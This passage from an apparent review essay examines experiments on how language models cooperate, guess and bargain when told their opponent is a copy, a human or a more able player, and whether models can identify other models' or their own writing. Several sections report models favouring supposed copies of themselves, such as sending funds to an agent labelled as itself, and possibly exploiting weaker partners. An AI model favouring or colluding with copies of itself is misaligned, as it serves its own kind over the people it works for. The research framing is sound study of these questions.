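| Neutral, collective | +0.14 → −0.66 | −0.47 → −1.29 | −1.85 → +0.31 | −3.35 → −0.21 |
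| Neutral, neutral | +0.51 → +0.30 | +0.47 → +0.18 | +0.19 → −0.17 | +0.11 → −0.40 |
| Neutral, selfish | +2.13 → −0.82 | +3.00 → −0.17 | +2.49 → +0.19 | +3.49 → +0.07 |
| Selfish, collective | +1.16 → −0.91 | +0.31 → −1.20 | −1.82 → −0.25 | −2.33 → −0.48 |
| Selfish, neutral | +2.15 → −0.45 | +2.25 → −0.28 | −1.23 → −0.32 | −1.07 → −0.51 |
| Selfish, selfish | +2.98 → +0.15 | +3.25 → +0.53 | +1.96 → −0.47 | +2.64 → −0.63 |

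The changes held up less well in the second study than Long and Teplica suggest when they describe them as conserved, if slightly less pronounced. The average size of the change fell from 1.8 points to 0.4. Of the 36 changes, 22 kept their sign and 14 reversed it, when about 18 would keep their sign by chance. When Sonnet 4 was selfish and GPT-4o collective, telling Sonnet that it was playing against itself raised its contribution by 3.85 points in the first study and lowered it by 0.32 in the second.

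The second study reproduced one part of the original pattern. GPT-4o, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 each had the collective instruction in three pairings, and the name lowered their contributions in eight of those nine cases in the first study and all nine in the second. The reductions became much smaller for GPT-4o and Qwen3, but Sonnet 4's grew from 0.2 to 0.9 points on average. The second study did not reproduce the increase under selfish instructions, which appeared in all nine cases in the first study but only four in the second.

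In both studies, naming the opponent made a statistically significant difference in five or six of the nine pairings, by the paper's count. That may be enough to show that a name can affect a model's play, but it is a poor basis for predicting whether a particular model will become more generous, let alone by how much.

Three things changed between the studies, so we can't tell which one made the effect shrink. Long and Teplica suspect that the repeated reminders had made the models more cautious. The request for reasoning could also have mattered, because a model that has to write about its decision every round has more chances to consider the opponent. The prompts themselves may also provide a less interesting explanation.

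### The missing instruction

In the paper's main text, the first study's selfish prompt with a name is "You will play a game with", followed by the name and an instruction to maximise payoff. The full version in the appendix lacks that instruction. If the models received the appendix version, the study compared models that were instructed to be selfish and read about an unnamed agent with models that had no selfish instruction. We would then expect higher contributions in the games with names, whatever the name was.

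The appendix may just contain a copying mistake. But the increase mostly vanished in the second study, whose printed prompts include the selfish instruction under both labels. We would expect this if the first study's prompts had really lacked the instruction, although the other changes between the studies could also explain it.

The collective prompts have a milder problem. The instruction to prioritise collective welfare comes at the beginning in the prompts without a name, but after the sentence about the opponent in the prompts with one. In the first study's printed version, another sentence then says that the model will play "one other AI agent", so the prompt describes the opponent twice. If the instruction had less effect in this later position, collective players would contribute less in the games with names, and this would look like distrust of a copy.

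The neutral prompts avoid both problems. In the first study they differ only in how they describe the opponent, so the pairing in which both models got neutral prompts is the cleanest comparison Long and Teplica made. All four models gave more in that pairing when they saw their own names, but only by 0.11 to 0.51 points out of 10, far less than 4 points.

In the second study, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4 again gave slightly more when both players were neutral, while Llama 4 and Qwen3 gave slightly less. The neutral prompts now differed in more than the name. The version without a name used the phrase "against another AI" and called that AI the model's opponent. The version with a name used "with" instead of "against" and referred to the players as "everyone". One might expect friendlier wording to encourage contributions, so it can't easily explain the reductions in most of the other pairings, but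 it could have partly offset them or produced the small increases.

### Before anyone has moved

The best evidence for a label effect comes from the first round, when the history *h* is empty and a model can't be reciprocating earlier contributions. The prompt also doesn't include the opponent's instruction. A collective GPT-4o gets the same prompt whether Sonnet 4 is collective, neutral or selfish, so its first moves in all three pairings can be pooled, which gives 300 games for each label.

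In the first study, every model except Llama 4 showed first-round gaps of 2 to 3 points between the labels. These gaps can't have come from one player copying another, because no one had moved yet. Llama 4's lack of such a gap also fits the idea that its later changes were mostly a response to Qwen3.

Long and Teplica also cite a significant first-round difference in the second study as evidence that the effect is real. That difference appears mainly with GPT-4o and Sonnet 4. In most of the pairings shown for Llama 4 and Qwen3, results under the two labels were statistically indistinguishable for the first quarter or half of the game. A selfish Llama 4 began defecting earlier, around the fifth round, if it had seen its own name. The label may have affected how it interpreted the moves it saw, as seems to have happened with the people who knew they were playing a program.

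Players have no history in the first round, so reciprocation can't explain a gap there, but a difference in wording could. Even in that round, one condition lacks a selfish instruction, and the collective instruction is in a different place. The first-round gap therefore shows that something in the prompt mattered. The neutral players offer the best evidence that the name was responsible. In the second study, for example, Sonnet 4's contributions with two neutral players differed significantly only in the first three rounds, and the wording around the name had changed there too.

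### Four real copies

The third study was the first in which a model told that it was playing itself really was. Long and Teplica had four copies of the same model, all given the same instruction, play one another 50 times for each combination of instruction and label. The players faced copies of themselves whether or not they were told so. These games therefore compare two labels with the real opponents held fixed, which Fernando's games did not do.

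Several models now gave more when they saw their own name. Under the collective instruction, Sonnet 4 gave up to about 2.5 points more per round, and Llama 4 up to 1.5 points more. Qwen3 gave significantly more for five rounds, then settled at around 8 points with or without the name. In the first two studies, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 had given less when they saw their own name under the same instruction. The collective instruction still came after the name, so its position alone is less likely to have caused those earlier reductions.

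The other instructions had mixed results. Selfish copies of Qwen3 gave up to 2.5 points more throughout the game, but selfish copies of Llama 4 stopped contributing earlier and gave significantly less. Neutral copies of Sonnet 4 gave more for about half of the game. GPT-4o showed no significant differences under any instruction.

These results don't show that models are kinder to real copies than to impostors, because the opponents were real copies under both labels and the games differed from the earlier ones in other ways. With four players, each point contributed returns only 0.4 to the giver, who therefore loses 0.6 of it instead of 0.2. Players also see only the total, so they can't tell who gave what. The prompt now referred to "three other" models with that name, which implies that the model reading it has the name too. A model that hadn't recognised its own name in the first two studies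 would have had more help here.

Playing against copies may also amplify a small initial difference. If the name makes all four players contribute a little more, each sees a larger pool and may respond by contributing even more. In the earlier studies, the name might have made one model more generous and its opponent less generous.

### Why a copy might be worth cooperating with

A selfish player may have a good reason to contribute when its opponent is a copy. Suppose it expects the other player to contribute *b* extra points for each extra point it contributes, because they think alike. In the two-player game, each extra point then returns 0.8 + 0.8*b*, which is more than the one point it gave up if *b* is above 0.25. With three opponents, the return is 0.4 + 1.2*b*, so *b* has to be above 0.5 for the player to gain.

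Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. One player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and a player that considers only what its choice causes will still contribute nothing. Evidential decision theory allows a player to treat its choice as evidence of what a similar player will do.

Many language models seem to reason evidentially. Before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time without a score. When they were given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation at scores between 60 and 80 percent. Their written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff and seldom about the common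 good.

GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, often treating the other player as an independent decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at a score of 80 percent, in seven of its ten answers, but never at 100 percent. Although there were only ten answers per score, these results show that believing an opponent to be similar can raise one model's cooperation and leave another's unchanged, so the differences between models in the public goods game aren't necessarily noise.

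However, similarity-based reasoning does not explain why collective models would give less to a supposed copy. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have been wary that an equally capable opponent would defect. They base this on remarks some of the models made, in the games with names, that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities. But the models seldom commented on playing themselves, and similar reasoning abilities could be as much a reason to trust the other player as to fear it.

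The paper's analysis of the written reasoning doesn't settle this either. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each explanation from uncooperative to cooperative. These scores mostly rose and fell with the contributions, and only 5 of the 72 correlations were negative. But Long and Teplica had lost the individual scores and could correlate only the averages for each round. If explanations and contributions both become less cooperative as a game goes on, their averages will be correlated even if the explanations don't reflect why a model made a particular choice.

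### Self, any name, or an equal

"GPT-4o" differs from "another AI agent" in at least three ways that could affect how GPT-4o plays. It is a specific name, it is GPT-4o's own name, and it implies an opponent of equal ability. To separate the effect of playing itself from the effect of seeing any model's name, Long and Teplica would have had to tell GPT-4o that it was playing a different, named model. They could have done this truthfully in the first two studies, where the opponent was in fact another model.

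There is some evidence that a name matters more when a model takes it to be its own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compared prompts such as "You are ChatGPT" and "You are not ChatGPT", and measured how favourably the model then responded to different models' names. Only the prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT produced a strong preference for that name, though merely mentioning a name sometimes had a weaker effect. These tests measured associations, not decisions in a game, so they don't show that a model would give up points for a player with its name.

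In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families agree on a leader or on whom to remove. When every agent could see a family name for itself and the others, the groups split along those names. They also split along the labels when the experimenters used false names or colours such as teal and coral. Without labels, the groups didn't split along family lines. So a false name could have affected GPT-4o by marking which agents were in its group, rather than through expectations about what another GPT-4o is like or how well it plays.

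The public goods game did not include a comparison with a rival model's name. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) makes that comparison in a different setting. Claude Opus 4.8 ran one of two purchasing desks in a simulated department. It had enough money to buy the six items on its own list, while the other desk had no money. Opus could send the other desk $1,987 to pay for everything on that desk's list, but it would then have to give up at least one of its own items. The other desk's agent was either another copy of Opus or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Opus was shown one of these two names for the agent, which could be true or false, and its prompt also told it which model it was.

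The table shows how often Opus sent the money, out of 80 sessions for each combination.

| Name Opus saw | The other agent was Opus 4.8 | The other agent was GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 59% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 26% |

Opus gave in 55 percent of sessions when the other agent was labeled Opus and 21 percent when it was labeled GPT-5.5. Which model was actually asking for the money made almost no difference (37 percent for Opus and 39 percent for GPT-5.5). Only the name in the wording changed across the four combinations, and the other agent always saw its own true name, so the false label couldn't directly change how it asked. This is much cleaner evidence of a label effect than the public goods game provides. It also rules out the idea that any model's name would have the same effect.

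We can't tell from this result whether Opus favoured its own name or disfavoured GPT-5.5, because every session named the other agent. The preference also isn't common to all models. When Cassel and colleagues tried every combination of five models with truthful names, the models gave to their own kind in 13.5 percent of sessions and to other models in 11.5 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grok 4.3 never gave anything to another Grok.

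For Opus, at least, the stated reasons had little to do with ability. In 40 further sessions between two real copies, a judge model found 10 in which Opus's own summary of its reasoning cited the other agent's identity as an influence on its decision. Opus reasoned that copies of itself weren't really in competition, or that a copy's request was trustworthy. When Cassel and colleagues repeated the judging, the count varied between 8 and 11.

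Long and Teplica also proposed telling models that they were playing humans. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tried a similar label in coordination games, in which players do best by giving the same answer, and found that it made little difference to how often a model's answers agreed. In such games neither player gains by failing to cooperate, so there is less reason to treat a person differently from a program.

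None of these experiments varied the opponent's supposed ability while keeping its identity the same. Cassel and colleagues found that Opus showed more consideration for models with more parameters, the numbers that training sets. Parameter count is a rough guide to ability, but they were studying concern for other models' welfare, and Opus's behavior may reflect an assumption that larger models have more welfare to consider.

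## Telling a model how able its opponents are: guessing games and chess

The simplest way to change a model's estimate of its opponents' ability is to describe them as more or less able. Several experimenters have done this with the guessing game that Agranov and colleagues gave their students, in which each player picks a number and the one closest to two thirds of the average wins. Players move only once and don't exchange messages, so the prompt is the model's only source of information about its opponents.

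Most recent models guess lower when the prompt describes more skilled opponents. A sensible player would do the same, so the result is weak evidence for some of the larger claims people have based on it.

### From 50 down to 0

Game theorists classify players in this game by how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player doesn't think about the others at all and picks about 50 on average. Each higher level answers the one below it, with 33, 22, 15 and so on. In general, a level-*k* player picks

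50 × (2/3)^*k*

These numbers shrink towards 0. If all the players reason perfectly and know that the others do too, they all answer 0, and none of them could do better by choosing another number.

But 0 is a poor answer when the other players don't reason that far. If the guesses average 30, the best guess is 20. Someone who answers 0 misses by 20 and loses to someone who answers 30, who misses by 10. A good reasoner will therefore guess higher against poor reasoners than against good ones.

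In small groups a player's own number also affects the average noticeably. Suppose there are *n* players and the others average *m*. A guess *g* is exactly on target when

*g* = (2/3) × ((*n* − 1)*m* + *g*) / *n*

and solving for *g* gives 2(*n* − 1)*m* / (3*n* − 2). With eight players and an average of 50 among the others, that is 31.8, the best answer for Agranov's students against computers that chose at random.

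### Twenty against humans, zero against AIs

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The prompt described the opponents as humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Each model answered 50 times per label, for a total of 4,200 answers. There were no real opponents, so only the label could make a systematic difference in a model's answers.

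Kim classified 21 of the 28 models as telling the opponents apart. Their median guesses were 20 against humans, 0 against other AIs and 0 against AIs like themselves. Twelve of them guessed 0 against both kinds of AI. The table shows the median guesses of six of the 28 models.

| Model | Humans | Other AI models | AI models like you |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 9 | 7.5 |
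| GPT-4o | 22 | 15 | 11 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 15 | 3 | 15 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Kim concludes that the 21 models are self-aware and rank themselves as more rational than other AIs, and other AIs as more rational than humans. Kim uses "self-aware" to mean only that a model reasons differently about different types of opponent, and makes no claim about consciousness. But a player can tell humans from AIs without having any concept of itself.

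People show the same difference. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had people play a three-player version against ChatGPT and Claude. The participants chose significantly lower numbers than they did against other people, according to *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), which compares studies of this kind. They chose lower numbers because they expected the programs to reason well, not because they thought of themselves as language models. They were wrong about the programs, which had both answered 50 and would have lost to any lower guess.

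### How the sorting affects the ranking

Kim reports that all 21 self-aware models guessed lower against AIs than against humans, but a model had to show this difference to count as self-aware. Counting all 28 models gives a fairer figure, with 23 guessing significantly lower against other AIs.

The sorting also favours the claim that models rank themselves above other AIs, because it removes models that contradict this ranking and so makes it look more consistent among the rest. Gemini 2.0 Flash's median guess was 16 against humans and 10 against other AIs, a clear difference by Kim's test. But Kim put it in the group without self-awareness because its median against AIs like itself was 10.5, half a point too high. Kim put Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in the same group after its median rose from 3 to 15.

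Even with this help, the difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you" was small. Among the 21 selected models, the median difference was 0 and the mean was 1.15 points. The mean over all 28 models was 0.45 points, although Flash-Lite alone accounts for much of the drop.

The twelve models that usually answered 0 had no room to go lower, so their medians could not show a preference for their own kind. But eleven of them had a lower average against AIs like themselves, and the twelfth answered 0 every time. GPT-4.1's average, for example, fell from 5.1 to 0.9. Kim didn't select these models for having a lower average, so the phrase "like you" probably had some effect.

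This could still be a response to ability. "Other AI models" might include GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually answered 50 whoever it was playing. When GPT-5 is told that its opponents are like GPT-5, it can rule out opponents that weak, so a lower guess makes sense. A frontier model is also correct to treat models like itself as more able than the average AI.

A model that took "like you" to mean exact copies of itself might expect every player to pick the same number. They would then all tie, whether the number was 0 or 70, so this reasoning doesn't favour 0 or any other guess, though it could justify contributing in the public goods game.

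### Were the guesses any good?

Kim infers from the high guesses against humans that models have a low opinion of human reasoning, and warns that they may discount what people tell them. But 20 is the best guess against people who average 30, and people often average more than that. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) cites Rosemarie Nagel's experiment, which made the game well known. Her students averaged 36.7, so the best guess would have been about 24. By that standard, models that guessed 20 slightly overestimated people.

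If anything, the models overestimated other AIs. The 28 models' mean guess against "other AI models" was 8.6, calculated from the averages Kim publishes. If they had all played one another, the target would have been about 5.8, and a guess of 6 would have beaten every guess of 0. Many of the models seem to have assumed that other AIs reason perfectly, but several models in the study did not reason perfectly.

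The exact wording of the prompts is also somewhat uncertain. The paper's methods section gives the labels as "other AI models" and "AI models like you", but its results section describes both as "advanced" AI models. If the prompts included the word "advanced", they explicitly described the opponents as able, which makes the lower guesses even less surprising. Kim also used only one wording for each label, and acknowledges that phrases such as "like you" and "Take a deep breath" may have influenced the results.

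### Students, experts and test scores

A label such as "humans" or "other AI models" changes the kind of opponent as well as its likely ability. Alekseenko and colleagues kept the opponents human and varied the group they came from. They tested five models in 16 versions of the guessing game and collected 50 answers from each model in each version. Some opponents were first-year economics students and others people at academic conferences. In other versions, the opponents had scored high or low on the cognitive reflection test, a short test of whether people can resist an obvious but wrong answer.

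The table gives the average guesses in the versions with a target of two thirds of the average, and 18 or 24 players.

| Opponents | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 20.6 | 26.1 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 15.9 |
| Conference audience | 15.3 | 20.5 | 21.6 | 7.4 | 0.7 |
| Low test scores | 27.9 | 30.4 | 23.9 | 24.9 | 23.1 |
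| High test scores | 8.5 | 8.6 | 19.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Every model guessed lower against high scorers than against low scorers. GPT-4o mini's average guess fell by only about 4 points, while Gemini's fell by more than 24.

The models also differed in how well they judged the people described. In real games, first-year students had averaged 29.3 and a conference audience 19.0, so the best guesses were about 19 and 12. Claude came fairly close to both. Against the experts, Llama guessed almost 0, which greatly overestimated them, and GPT-4o guessed 20.5, which would have suited the students better.

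Only fairly capable models seem to adapt to an opponent's stated ability. Alekseenko and colleagues also tested older Llama models of five sizes. The three smallest, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, guessed slightly higher against high scorers than against low scorers. Against high scorers, the 70-billion-parameter model guessed about 5 points lower, and the 405-billion-parameter model guessed 22 points lower. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a similar finding that people below a certain level of cognitive ability don't adapt to their opponents' level at all.

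### Who was supposed to be clever?

The prompt told the model that it belonged to the same group as its opponents, with the same skills, knowledge and intelligence, so describing the opponents as cleverer also made the model's own character cleverer. This instruction makes sense for comparing the models with the people in earlier experiments, as Alekseenko and colleagues wanted to do. But it makes lower guesses hard to interpret, because the model may have expected better play from its opponents or may have been acting the part of a cleverer person.

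The two-player games are a useful test because the opponent's ability shouldn't matter. Suppose one player answers 20 and the other 30. Their average is 25, the target is 16.7, and 20 wins. With two players, the lower number always wins, so an answer of 0 can never do worse than any other. A player who understands this has no reason to treat a student and an expert differently.

All five models still guessed differently against strong and weak opponents. Gemini's guesses averaged 22.6 against a student and 5.5 against an expert from a conference audience, while Claude's averaged 21.7 and 13.9. Alekseenko and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the explanations in the 500 answers, and it found none that recognised 0 as the safe choice whatever the opponent did.

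The models' guesses therefore changed with the description of the opponent even when adapting could gain them nothing. Perhaps the models failed to account for how the two-player game differs and reasoned as they would in a larger group. They may also have imitated the people described, since real experts choose lower numbers than real students in the two-player game too, and most experts also fail to choose 0.

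A further test gives some support to the idea that the models were playing a part. When Alekseenko and colleagues told the models that they themselves had a high or low test score, the difference between the two conditions grew for all five models. In the two-thirds game, the gap between Llama's guesses grew from 23 points to 33. But the new sentence also drew more attention to test scores in general, so the result isn't conclusive. To find out whether the models were playing a part, an experimenter would have to keep a model's description of itself fixed and tell it that its opponents were clever in some games and less clever in others.

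Rewording the prompt usually didn't change the direction of the effect. Alekseenko and colleagues replaced many of the words with synonyms in one test, and in another they turned the game into a television show in which contestants put stones into a pot. Across both tests, the models guessed lower against the more able of two groups in 39 of 40 comparisons, and the one exception came from GPT-4o mini.

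The size of the effect was much less stable. GPT-4o's guess against the conference audience fell from 20.5 to 7.6 in the television version, a bigger change than replacing students with experts had produced in the original prompt. We can therefore learn from an experiment with a single wording, such as Kim's, that a model responds to a label, but little about how strongly it generally does so.

### Opponents up to nine levels deep

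A player told only that its opponent is an "expert" or an "AI" doesn't know exactly what to expect. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) instead told four models how many steps ahead their opponents reasoned, from none to nine. They designed the games so that each level of opponent called for a different answer.

In one game, two players each ask for a number of points from 50 to 70 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly 2 less than the other gets a bonus of 24, and a player who asks for 1 less gets a bonus of 8. A naive player asks for 70. The best reply to 70 is 68, which earns 92 points with the bonus, and the best reply to 68 is 66. A level-9 opponent is nine such steps down from 70 and asks for 52, so the best reply is 50.

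Across four games, the models gave exactly the right answer 41 to 92.5 percent of the time, depending on the model and the game. At least 80 percent of their answers were within one level of the right one. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro were exactly right in at least 71 percent of trials in every game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was exactly right only about half the time, but nearly all its other answers were one level off.

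Sonnet's mistakes may be partly due to how its opponents were described. Zhang and Sarkar described the four weakest kinds of opponent in ordinary language, such as "a deeply strategic thinker", and said what each believed about the model. For stronger opponents, they gave only the level number and an explanation of what levels meant. Sonnet began to fall one level short exactly when the descriptions changed. Zhang and Sarkar acknowledge that the required reasoning also became deeper at that point, so the results can't show how much each change contributed.

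These games also provide evidence about whether models work out their answers or remember them. The two-thirds game has appeared in decades of research, and a model could have learned that people answer about 22 and perfect reasoners answer 0. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, argues that models similarly retrieve a stock level of reasoning for a type of game. In a repeated public goods game, Teo's models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but they didn't contribute less in the last round even when the prompt identified it. They seemed to respond to the type of game and ignore which round it was.

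Teo didn't vary the opponents, but the same explanation could apply to Kim's results. The model might associate "humans" with the usual human answer and "AI models" with a perfect reasoner's answer, without considering what any particular opponent would do.

The results of one of Zhang and Sarkar's games are harder to explain this way. Five players sit in a ring and earn bonuses for choosing certain numbers relative to their neighbours'. The right answers at successively deeper levels of reasoning begin 17, 14, 11, 18. A model that simply kept subtracting 3 would answer 8 instead of 18. Gemma was right in 71 percent of trials, and Qwen and DeepSeek in about 86 percent. These models, at least, seem able to work out a reply to an opponent of stated ability in a game they are unlikely to have seen. Teo tested an older family of models, Qwen 2.5, with at most 32 billion parameters, so both findings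 could be right.

### When the best reply is to share with the strong

Kim's game measures beliefs about ability, not honesty or cooperation. Players can't lie or make promises, and guessing 20 is no more cooperative than guessing 0. The same is true of most of Zhang and Sarkar's games, but one involves dividing a prize of 20 points.

Each player demands a whole number of points. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they asked for. If they add up to more, the player with the lower demand gets 80 percent of that demand and the other gets nothing. The table shows the best reply to opponents of different levels and what each side then receives.

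| Opponent's level | Opponent demands | Best reply | Model receives | Opponent receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 19 | 15.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| 8 | 12 | 11 | 8.8 | 0 |
| 9 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

Against every opponent up to level 8, the highest-scoring reply is to demand one point less than the opponent, which leaves the opponent with nothing. Against a level-9 opponent, undercutting earns 8 points and conceding earns 9. A model that maximized only its own score would therefore undercut every opponent except the strongest, with whom it would share the prize.

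This resembles what Fernando thought he had found in So Long Sucker, but a model can behave this way without any disposition to respect the strong or cheat the weak. It responds only to the demand it expects, so it would treat a naive player who always demanded 11 exactly as it treats the level-9 opponent. Zhang and Sarkar had also told the models to be rational and maximise their payoff. In this game, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek gave the right reply in 83.5 to 88 percent of trials, and Sonnet in 49 percent. These figures combine all ten levels, so they don't show how often the models conceded to the strongest opponent.

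Experiments with chess players illustrate how a cooperation rate can hide exploitation. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to stop and take the larger share of a pot or pass and let it grow. If both reason perfectly, the first player should stop at once. Alekseenko and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Palacios-Huerta and Volij in which stronger chess players exploited weaker ones who didn't play this way. A player can profit from an opponent who keeps passing by also passing, then stopping just before the opponent does. Until then, a strong player will appear more cooperative with a weak opponent than with an equal. But the connection with skill is disputed. Levitt and colleagues found in 2011 that people who were good at reasoning backwards from the end of a game were no more likely to stop early.

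Exploitation is easier to see in the prisoner's dilemma. Alekseenko and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues in which people of high ability cooperated less after learning that their partner's ability was low. Fernando claims something similar about Gemini. Experimenters could test models the same way, by changing only what the model is told about its partner's ability. They would also need to state whether the partner retaliates, to distinguish a best response from a habit of cheating weak partners.

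## Can a model tell which model it is dealing with?

Most of the experiments described so far assume that a model knows only what the prompt tells it about its opponent. If it can recognise the opponent from a few messages, hiding the name conceals little, and a false name may not convince it. Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't seem to have noticed that the names in Cassel and colleagues' purchasing experiment were false, but nobody had asked it to work out who was writing.

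When researchers tested this in 2025, most models performed little better than chance. By late 2026 the best models could name the company behind nearly any text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but they could hardly ever identify the exact model if it was recent.

### Picking a family from a list

In *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind*, Choi, Li and colleagues call this ability interlocutor awareness. They collected answers from nine models in five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral). The models solved maths problems, completed code, summarised news, made conversation, and answered questions about elections and moral values. An identifier model then read one answer at a time and chose one of the five families or "Cannot Identify". A random guess among the five families would be right 20 percent of the time, or 17 percent if "Cannot Identify" were included as a sixth option.

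The paper reports most results as F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Recall is the share of GPT's answers that the identifier attributes to GPT. Precision is the share of its "GPT" verdicts that are correct. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1, and it is low if either quantity is low.

Models scored highest at identifying answers from their own family. On maths, the GPT models scored 0.37 at identifying GPT answers, far above their scores for any other family. Many models correctly attributed more than 90 percent of their own family's answers, and the paper concludes that models reliably recognise members of their own family.

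### Recognition or habit

A model that always answered "GPT" would do about as well as the GPT models. Two of the nine authors were GPT models, so its precision would be 2/9, or 0.22. Its recall would be 1, because it would never miss a GPT answer. Its F1 score would therefore be 0.36, almost the same as the GPT models' 0.37. The accuracies above 90 percent aren't evidence of recognition either, since this model would correctly label all of GPT's answers.

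In a follow-up test, the two GPT identifiers scored 0.34 for GPT and between 0.00 and 0.02 for each of the other four families, which is consistent with answering "GPT" nearly every time. The two Claude identifiers scored 0.42 for Claude and 0.41 for GPT, so they identified GPT better than the GPT models did. Choosing between "Claude" and "GPT" by coin toss would score about 0.31 for each, so the Claude models' higher scores suggest that they did recognise something.

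Choi and colleagues ran this follow-up to check whether the identifiers favoured certain positions in the list. Shuffling the options changed the scores very little. This rules out a bias toward the letter A, which had stood for GPT, but not a bias toward the name GPT. The paper's example of a mistake looks like this kind of name bias. Llama 3.3 described a summary by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as concise and formal, and attributed it to Llama.

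Even a correct guess at a model's family is little guide to its ability, because each family includes strong and weak models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tried to name the exact model that wrote some code, and succeeded between 0 and 26 percent of the time, depending on the model. When it guessed model size from four ranges, it supposedly chose the right one for Claude 3.5 Haiku 75 percent of the time, but the paper lists Haiku's size as unknown, so it isn't clear how anyone could check the answer. For the other three models, Sonnet guessed the size correctly 15 to 25 percent of the time, no better than chance.

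Familiarity may also make a model easier to identify. Accuracy averaged 33.8 percent for models released before the identifier's training cutoff, the date when its training text ends, and 14.9 percent for later ones. The training text could include samples of the earlier models' writing. But some of the gap may reflect better identifiers, because the two averages come from different mixes of identifiers. According to the dates in the paper, the training text of GPT-4o-mini and both Llama models ended before any of the nine models being identified came out, so their results could count only toward the lower average. The higher average came largely from Claude and DeepSeek models, and DeepSeek's were the best at identifying models from other families.

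In another test, models tried to identify a hidden partner by chatting with it for up to three turns, without being allowed to ask who it was. Most did better with more turns, but GPT and Claude models did not improve consistently. The main measure was generous because it counted a success if any of up to ten attempts was correct. Ten random guesses among the six model families in that test would include a correct one about 84 percent of the time.

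### Does a model know its own writing?

A model that can't recognise its own writing is unlikely to know when it is playing against a copy of itself. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) collected texts of about 100 and 500 words from ten models and asked each model which texts it had written. In the yes-or-no version of the test, only a tenth of the texts were the model's own, so answering "no" every time would be 90 percent accurate. The models averaged 82 percent on the short texts and 72 percent on the long ones, and none beat 90 percent.

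When the models had to choose a text's author from a list of all ten models, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. They named GPT or Claude models in up to 97.7 percent of their answers, though those models had written 40 percent of the texts. Only four or five of the ten ever named themselves as the author. GPT-4.1 named itself every time, so it was right only about its own texts.

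Other studies had found that models can recognise their own writing. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the disagreement to the format of the tests. Models did better when they compared two answers to the same request, one of them their own, than when they judged a single answer. In these comparisons, the answer a model claimed as its own was closely correlated with the one it thought was better.

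This habit makes it easier for a model to tell its own answer from a weak author's than from a strong one's. St. Amand and colleagues compared models by their ratings on Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. According to their fitted line, models identified their own answer about 60 percent of the time on average when the other author was equally rated. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for each 100 points by which the other author was rated higher. The average model would therefore be right about 45 percent of the time against an author rated 100 points higher, which is below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

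Most models still did better than chance against equally rated authors, so quality doesn't fully explain their accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 would be right about 72 percent of the time when comparing two answers and 62 percent when judging one. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures would be 75 and 51 percent.

These results make the effects of identity and ability harder to separate in a game with hidden names. If a model takes good writing as a sign of its own authorship, it may mistake a strong stranger for a copy of itself, but will seldom mistake a weak one for a copy. An experimenter could then attribute the model's greater cooperation with strong players to their ability, when the model cooperated because it took them for copies of itself.

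A model might also react differently to its own writing without being able to say who wrote it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models predicted the next words with less uncertainty after their own text than after another model's, even when all the models wrote as pirates. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found a clear signal in models' internal activity that separated their own news summaries from summaries by people. Neither result shows that a model treats a copy of itself differently, but a model that can't name the author might still do so.

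### Newer models, and newer authors

The latest models are much better at recognising other models. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026), five models read stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies. They had to name the company and model behind each text without a list of candidates. The table gives the percentage they got right.

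| Reader | Company, for texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Company, for texts from the other eight | Exact model, for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
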